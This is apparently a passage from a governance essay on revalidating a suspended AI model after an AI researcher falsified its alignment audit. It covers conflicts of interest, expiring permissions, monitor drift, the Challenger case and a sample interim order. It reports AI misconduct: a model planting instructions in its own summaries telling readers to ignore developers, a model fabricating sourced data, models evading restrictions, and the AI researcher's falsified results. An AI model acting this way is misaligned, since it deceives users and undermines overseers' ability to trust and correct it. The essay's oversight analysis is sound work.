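The staff who accepted the falsified audit know more about it than anyone else. They know which results surprised them, which questions they dropped and what the audit was supposed to rule out. They also have a reason to want the second audit to agree with the first, since a bad result would show that they had launched an unsafe model. They should answer the reviewers' questions and correct factual errors, but they shouldn't choose the tests, score them or vote on the restart.

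The executives who approved the launch have a weaker version of the same conflict of interest. Excluding all of them might leave nobody senior enough to decide, so a practical compromise is to let them veto a restart but not approve one alone.

Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. But someone who bases that decision on an AI system's summary has delegated much of the judgement, and OpenAI has disclosed several cases of unreliable reporting by its models. An unreleased model inserted instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore developers' messages, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Another model couldn't find the earnings figures a user wanted, so it invented some and presented them as data from the requested source, according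 to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI cautions that these reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

A complete ban on AI assistance would make revalidation very slow. The company can instead follow the rule suggested earlier for sandbox tests and use AI systems to find faults, but not to show that there are none. An AI system's favourable report should not count towards a restart until people have reproduced the result from the original records. No AI system should have a vote, and the discredited AI researcher and closely related models should not be used in the work at all.

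### How temporary permissions become permanent

Risk accumulates when the interim period is extended repeatedly. Suppose the company lets a suspended model run for two weeks, which adds one in a million to the chance of a catastrophe. Each two-week extension adds the same amount and looks just as small to whoever approves it, but after a year the total is 26 in a million. Whoever considers an extension should therefore compare the total risk added since the suspension with a limit set on the first day, which would work like the 14-day limit in the nuclear example.

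An expiry date also needs a consequence. If the model keeps running until someone orders it to stop, a busy executive can extend the permission by doing nothing. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, according to IT之家, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. A developer could treat permissions the same way, so that they end unless someone renews them. If suddenly losing the service would be unsafe for customers, the system could switch them to an older model.

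A halt should last until its conditions are met, however long that takes. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said of the August restrictions in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the requirements were met. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly argues that slowing AI development means allowing enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay. Axios notes that nothing guarantees the companies will allow themselves enough time.

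People can also come to see a fault as normal. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened at NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members, because rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. They came to expect damage that had once alarmed them. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", and it did not require anyone to break the rules knowingly.

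The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and managers overruled them. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* uses this case to argue for vetoes, because the engineers could only advise. A veto would probably have stopped that launch, but Vaughan's account suggests it would have done less on the earlier flights, when the engineers themselves had accepted the damage to the boosters.

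In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz sees something similar in the reaction to OpenAI's long-running model. He writes that people have become "numb" to models that get around their restrictions, and warns against patching one symptom after another while the underlying problem remains. He still praises OpenAI for taking the model offline and describing the failures candidly.

Monitoring can drift in the same way. OpenAI plans to keep adjusting Astra's safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Each change may be sensible, but after 20 changes the monitor might block very little. To catch this, a developer can repeat the same planted violations after every change and compare the results with those from the first day, not last month's. Someone who took no part in the earlier extensions should also sign each new one, since they haven't got used to the fault.

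Finally, the company can lower the standard to fit the evidence. If a second audit falls slightly short, arguing that the standard was too strict is much easier than starting again. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework while many Astra workloads were still on hold because of a finding under that framework. OpenAI described its new standards as higher, and they may well be, but outsiders can't compare them with old standards they have never seen. A company can avoid the suspicion that it changed the standard to get a pass by setting its criteria before any results arrive and applying any relaxation only to future cases.

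Publication supports all of these devices, because outsiders can see when a deadline passes or a criterion changes. OpenAI has already given itself six business days to disclose misaligned behaviour if a case is ready for disclosure, and 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer. OpenAI also wrote that decisions about AI development should draw on evidence that outsiders can examine for themselves, a principle that clearly applies to restart decisions. The company can publish the criteria and the results, and share details that would help an attacker only with the outside reviewer.

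### A sample interim order

The following order is an example for the invented company. A real company would have to justify its own dates and numbers.

> **Interim order, 1 March**
>
> **Reason.** The AI researcher falsified results in another project. Nobody may rely on its alignment audit or its tests of the monitor.
>
> **Training.** Staff stop the run today and store the last saved version securely.
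>
> **Deployment.** The current model loses its internet and code tools today. By 6 March, customers move to last year's model, if staff have confirmed that its safety evidence does not depend on the AI researcher. Otherwise, the service stops on 6 March.
>
> **Internal use.** General use ends today. The network scanner may read logs and raise alerts until 15 March, when its access ends automatically. The board's safety committee may extend this once, to 22 March.
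>
> **Testing.** Named staff may run the model in a closed environment until 30 June, only to repeat the audit and test the monitor. They may not change its parameters. Logs go to storage that nobody can alter.
>
> **Conditions for restarting.**
> 1. An outside team has repeated the audit without help from the AI researcher or related models.
> 2. The monitor has caught at least 294 of 300 violations written by people. If it fails, staff must repair it and use new violations for a second attempt.
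> 3. The estimated chance that the model is unsafe is below 0.5%, using the method and starting odds recorded before launch.
> 4. Staff have listed everything the AI researcher worked on and checked whatever the safety case relies on.
>
> **Decisions.** Any safety or security engineer may stop an activity that this order permits. A restart requires the signatures of the outside reviewer, the head of safety and the board's safety committee. Staff who relied on the original audit may give evidence but may not sign.
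>
> **Changes.** The reviewer may add conditions. Nobody may relax one while this order is in force.
>
> **Publication.** The company publishes this order within six business days, and the grounds for any restart before it happens.
>
> **End.** If the conditions have not been met by 30 June, the company withdraws the safety case. The model then stays out of use until a new case has been approved.
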